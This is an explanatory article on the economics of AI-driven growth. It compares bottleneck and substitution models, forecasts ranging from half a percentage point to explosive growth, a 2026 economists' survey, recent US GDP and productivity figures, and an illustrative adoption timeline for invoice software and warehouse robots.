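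AI assisted with about 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If those tasks took up 5.7% of working time, an AI that finished them instantly would have raised output by only 6%, and one that halved the time they took would have raised it by 3%.

### Substitution and moving workers

The formula assumes that firms need every task in fixed proportions, as a delivery needs one driver and one van. But firms can often use more of whatever has become cheap. A retailer with cheap AI forecasts can hold less stock and employ fewer people to move it.

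Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If a task becomes 10% cheaper relative to the others, firms use roughly 10σ% more of it relative to the others. When σ is below 1, they spend a smaller share of their money on the task as it gets cheaper. If workers move freely between tasks, the gain in output is

((1 − a) + a × s^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

This formula reduces to the bottleneck formula when σ is 0 and becomes s^a, which has no upper limit, when σ is 1. The table shows the factor by which output rises when a technology speeds up half of the work.

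| σ | Ten times faster, workers move | Unlimited speed, workers move | Unlimited speed, freed workers idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | no limit | no limit |
| 2 | 5.5 | no limit | no limit |

Total output depends as much on what the freed workers do as on σ. A delivery firm that processes invoices instantly won't deliver more parcels unless it also gets more drivers, for example by retraining its invoice clerks. Retraining takes time, so an economy should start close to the last column and move towards the one before it over several years.

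### Weak links in the American economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) model US growth around bottleneck tasks, which they call weak links. They set σ at 0.3, partly because the share of business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If firms could easily use computing in place of other things, that share should have risen.

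Software makes up about 2% of American GDP. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Jones and Tonetti also consider AI with unlimited productivity that does all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP. They report that output would rise by 18%, though their formula gives 19%.

Charles Jones again found a 19% gain in output in a journal article that summer, this time from automating half of the economy's inputs, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). That result requires a σ of 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) reports for the model. With a σ of 0.3, the gain would be 35%.

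In all these results, the freed workers stay idle. In the example with a third of GDP, cognitive work accounts for half of all pay. If everyone who did it moved to the remaining human jobs, and did them as well as the people already there, output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. If investors then doubled the stock of machines and buildings, output would reach 2.4 times its original level. So 19% is a reasonable guess for the first few years after such a change, but much too low for the long run.

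The full model adds a feedback loop in which output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including some of the research. To set the loop's speed, Jones and Tonetti estimated that American businesses had automated 33% of their tasks by 1950 and 81% by 2023. Over that period, machines improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs. If this continues, growth in income per person rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% above the old trend.

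A second simulation assumes the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where the machines' lead was 9.5 points a year. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Unless some tasks always need people, incomes become infinite before 2060, so a limit from outside the model, such as energy, would have to stop the acceleration. Newer simulations in Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, show growth of up to 13%, which Bayesian Investor dates to 2040.

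The fast simulation starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2% a year, well above the roughly 2.4% a year that American GDP grew from 2021 to 2025. The slow simulation depends on shaky measurements, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in each decade. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' lead falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1. The estimate of a similar lead across the economy's main sectors also changed between drafts, from at least 5 points in the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), published in February, to at least 3 by late March.

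Bayesian Investor objects that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human. If robots can do any job, investors can buy more of whatever is scarce, and growth is limited by how fast the robots can reproduce themselves. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines have taken over the last task, so the dispute is mostly about dates. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match typical workers at general labour by about 2030 and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. The 2030 date looks too early given the state of robot hands in late 2026.

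### An economy with AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computers can do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing, including physical work through machines they control, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. In his model, some work, such as producing energy, has to expand for the economy to keep growing. Other work, perhaps including hospitality and live entertainment, can stay the same size without limiting growth.

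Computers eventually do all the essential kinds of work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. In the simplest case, where all work is essential, output becomes

Y = A × (Q + H)

Before AGI, more computing makes people's work more valuable. After AGI, the contributions of computing and people add together, so output is A(Q + H), where Q is the supply of computing, H is the computing it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is the output from each unit of computing. Because Q keeps growing while H stays fixed, output ends up growing as fast as computing, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Wages don't fall towards zero, because each worker still saves the computing it would take to replace them.

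A rough calculation suggests how long this might take. At the low end of Restrepo's range, a human brain performs 10^16 operations a second, so eight billion people perform about 8 × 10^25. The world's AI chips, equivalent to 15 million H100s in January 2026, can perform about 1.5 × 10^22. If their capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, they will match the combined capacity of human brains in a little over nine years, or about fourteen at the high end of the range. This estimate assumes software as efficient as the brain, and it gives only the date at which Q equals H.

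Restrepo also shows that wages depend on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each task gradually and wages adjust smoothly. If computing power is plentiful and only the software is missing, a whole occupation can lose its work as soon as that software is available.

In *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that computing will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. The price of microprocessors of a given quality fell by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Without cheaper chips, twice the computing would cost about twice as much, and people could remain the cheaper choice for many tasks. Thompson and colleagues also point out that Restrepo's basic model leaves out land, energy and minerals.

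One of their examples is out of date. They used the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 to illustrate how slowly some abilities improve with more computing power, because the best AI then scored 16% on it and the average person 62%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz.

### Physical work decades later

Restrepo lets the amount of computing vary from task toask, but he doesn't separate cognitive work from physical work. Bara (2025) adds this distinction in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*. Moravec's paradox is that tasks people find easy, such as walking or picking up a cup, are often harder for machines than mathematics. Bara assumes that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as an hour of cognitive work, that each kind makes up half of the economy, and that computing grows 22% a year. Under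 these assumptions, AI takes over cognitive work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. Between those two dates, workers keep half of all income.

The dates themselves mean little. Bara starts with 10^22 operations a year for the whole world, which today's AI chips can together do in about a second, so automation arrives far too late. His economy also has only about 500,000 full-time workers, which makes automation arrive too early.

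The gap between the dates is more informative, because it depends on neither choice:

gap = ln(cost ratio) / growth rate of computing

If the ratio is ten million and computing grows 22% a year (a continuous rate of 0.2), the delay is about 81 years. If computing grows 2.5-fold a year, the delay is less than 18 years. The ratio is a rough guess, and Bara's physical work is limited only by computing, whereas real robots also need gears and factories.

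Output keeps growing while robots lag behind software, at half the rate of computing, because Bara sets the elasticity of substitution (σ) between cognitive and physical work at 1. If σ were 0.3, more cognitive work would soon add almost nothing to output until robots caught up.

### The case for explosive growth

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as a year in which world output rises more than 30% above its previous peak. At that rate, output doubles in 2.6 years. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that widespread automation will cause such growth by 2100.

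Restrepo takes the growth of computing as given, while Erdil and Besiroglu let the economy buy more of it. As the economy got richer, it could add AI workers, which it can't simply do with human workers today. Some of these AI workers would do research that makes all the others more productive. Doubling the inputs could then more than double output, and growth would speed up by itself.

New ideas get harder to find, which works against this acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu use American estimates that doubling research raises productivity by about 25% in the long run (an exponent of 0.32). Growth accelerates if this exponent and the one for capital add up to more than 1, so the exponent for capital has to be above 0.68. If doubling all the machines and AI workers doubles output even without new ideas, that exponent is 1, and the condition is easily met. In Restrepo's model, the same estimate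 would make output grow only about a third faster than computing, because extra output doesn't lead to more chips.

Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument does not depend on new ideas. They estimate that the computing needed to match one worker costs about $15,000, and calculate that output could then grow 30% a year if people saved about a fifth of output. At $150,000 per worker, people would have to save everything they produced to reach the same growth rate. The cost estimate excludes robot bodies and assumes that AI software can match the brain's efficiency. Their third argument is that automating many tasks within a few years would cause a large but possibly temporary jump in output.

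They also name several things that could prevent explosive growth, including strict regulation and shortages of land or energy. A 50% chance of explosive growth over 75 years is compatible with very little happening in the next ten.

### Half a percentage point a year

The economist Tyler Cowen expects AI to add about half a percentage point a year to growth. He argues that much of the economy is in sectors that change slowly, such as government, health care and education. An extra half point a year would make the economy about 16% larger after thirty years than it would otherwise have been.

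The forecasts in the largest recent survey imply a similar boost. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports a survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and about 400 members of the public, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected GDP to grow 2.5% a year in both 2025–29 and 2045–49, compared with typical official and private forecasts of about 2.0% for the medium term and 1.7% for the long term.

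These economists expected AI to keep improving. On average, they gave a 47% chance to moderate progress by 2030, with AI able to do almost any freelance programming job that takes a person five days. They gave another 14% to rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can help in any home or factory. When asked to assume rapid progress, they raised their growth forecasts only to 3.3% for 2025–29 and 3.5% for 2045–49. AI experts expected 5.3% in the later period.

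The 3.3% is easy to understand, because in that scenario the most capable AI might not arrive until 2030. The 3.5% is harder to explain, because by the late 2040s AI that does most work as cheaply and reliably as people would have been available for at least fifteen years. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economists' rapid scenario makes output in 2050 about 25% higher than their main forecast. The bottleneck formula gives the same 25% if machines completely take over an extra fifth of the work, but machines in the scenario could do most of the work.

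In their written explanations, the economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption, comparing AI to electricity and the personal computer. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. They were far from certain, with a typical range of 1% to 7% for the late 2040s. About 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, so the sample may not represent the profession.

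Experts disagreed more about what capable AI would do to the economy than about when it would arrive. A likely reason, given by Coey (2026) in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, is that economists take weak links much more seriously than AI researchers do. Forecasters' recent record supports AI researchers on AI's abilities and economists on its economic effects, since most forecasters underestimated those abilities but correctly expected little effect on GDP.

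Cowen's half a point fits an economy in which people remain the bottleneck. That description looks right for the next several years, but it would stop being a good guide if robots became able to do most physical work. Erdil and Besiroglu's 30% fits an economy in which people are no longer the bottleneck.

### Building AI and using it

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, Axios reported in November. That is growth of about 1.1% over the three months. The government had revised the figure upwards because of consumer spending and business investment driven by the AI build-out.

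Building AI adds to GDP before anyone uses it. Statisticians count a data centre as investment as its owner pays for the building and the chips, even if the site later stands empty. But they subtract imports, so a chip made in Taiwan adds almost nothing to American GDP when it arrives.

Construction also raises growth only while spending on it is rising. Suppose AI investment rises from $400 billion one year to $600 billion the next, and half of the increase pays for imports. The other $100 billion adds about 0.3 percentage points to growth in a $30 trillion economy. If investment then stays at $600 billion, it adds nothing to growth in the third year.

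The use of AI should show up mainly as higher output per hour of work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years, and close to the 2% a year by which American income per person has grown since 1870. So the national figures clearly show the boom in building AI, but not a boom from using it. The J-curve could be hiding some of the benefit while firms reorganise. AI also still assists with so little of the work that the bottleneck formula predicts a total gain of only a few per cent, spread over several years.

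### Two tasks from launch to routine use

Suppose good invoice-processing software and a good warehouse-picking robot go on sale on the same day, and a large online retailer wants both. The months in the table are invented, but each stage reflects the kinds of delay real buyers face.

| Stage | Invoice processing | Warehouse picking |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | month 0 | months 9–42 |
| Purchase and integration | months 0–6 | months 0–12 |
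| Reorganisation | months 3–18 | months 9–30 |
| Approval | months 6–12 | months 12–24 |
| In routine use | month 18 | month 42 |

The retailer can get the invoice software immediately, but it spends six months on legal and security checks and on connecting the software to its accounts. During those months, managers start deciding who will handle disputed bills. Auditors later check the new controls, and the last offices change their procedures in month 18.

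In its warehouses, the retailer first tests a few robots and connects them to its stock system. The manufacturer has a long queue of orders, so it delivers the remaining robots in batches until month 42. Meanwhile, the retailer rearranges the shelves, and safety inspectors decide how close to people the robots may work.

The stages for invoices add up to 27 months of work but take only 18 because they overlap. For picking, 78 months of work take 42. In each case the stage that finishes last sets the date, so faster safety approval would not bring the picking date forward. If the manufacturer delivered robots twice as fast, the last one would arrive halfway through month 26, but the warehouses would not be ready until month 30. The faster deliveries would therefore save 12 months rather than 16.5. Similarly, halving the time it takes to reorganise the offices would bring the invoice date forward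 only to month 12, when the auditors finish.

The task that is automated sooner also matters less to the retailer's output. If invoices take 2% of its staff's time and picking takes 20%, automating the invoices completely raises output per worker by 2% in month 18. Automating the picking as well brings the total gain to 28% in month 42, or to 20% if people still pick a quarter of the items. Every other retailer can also buy the invoice software on the first day, but most will have to wait longer for the robots.
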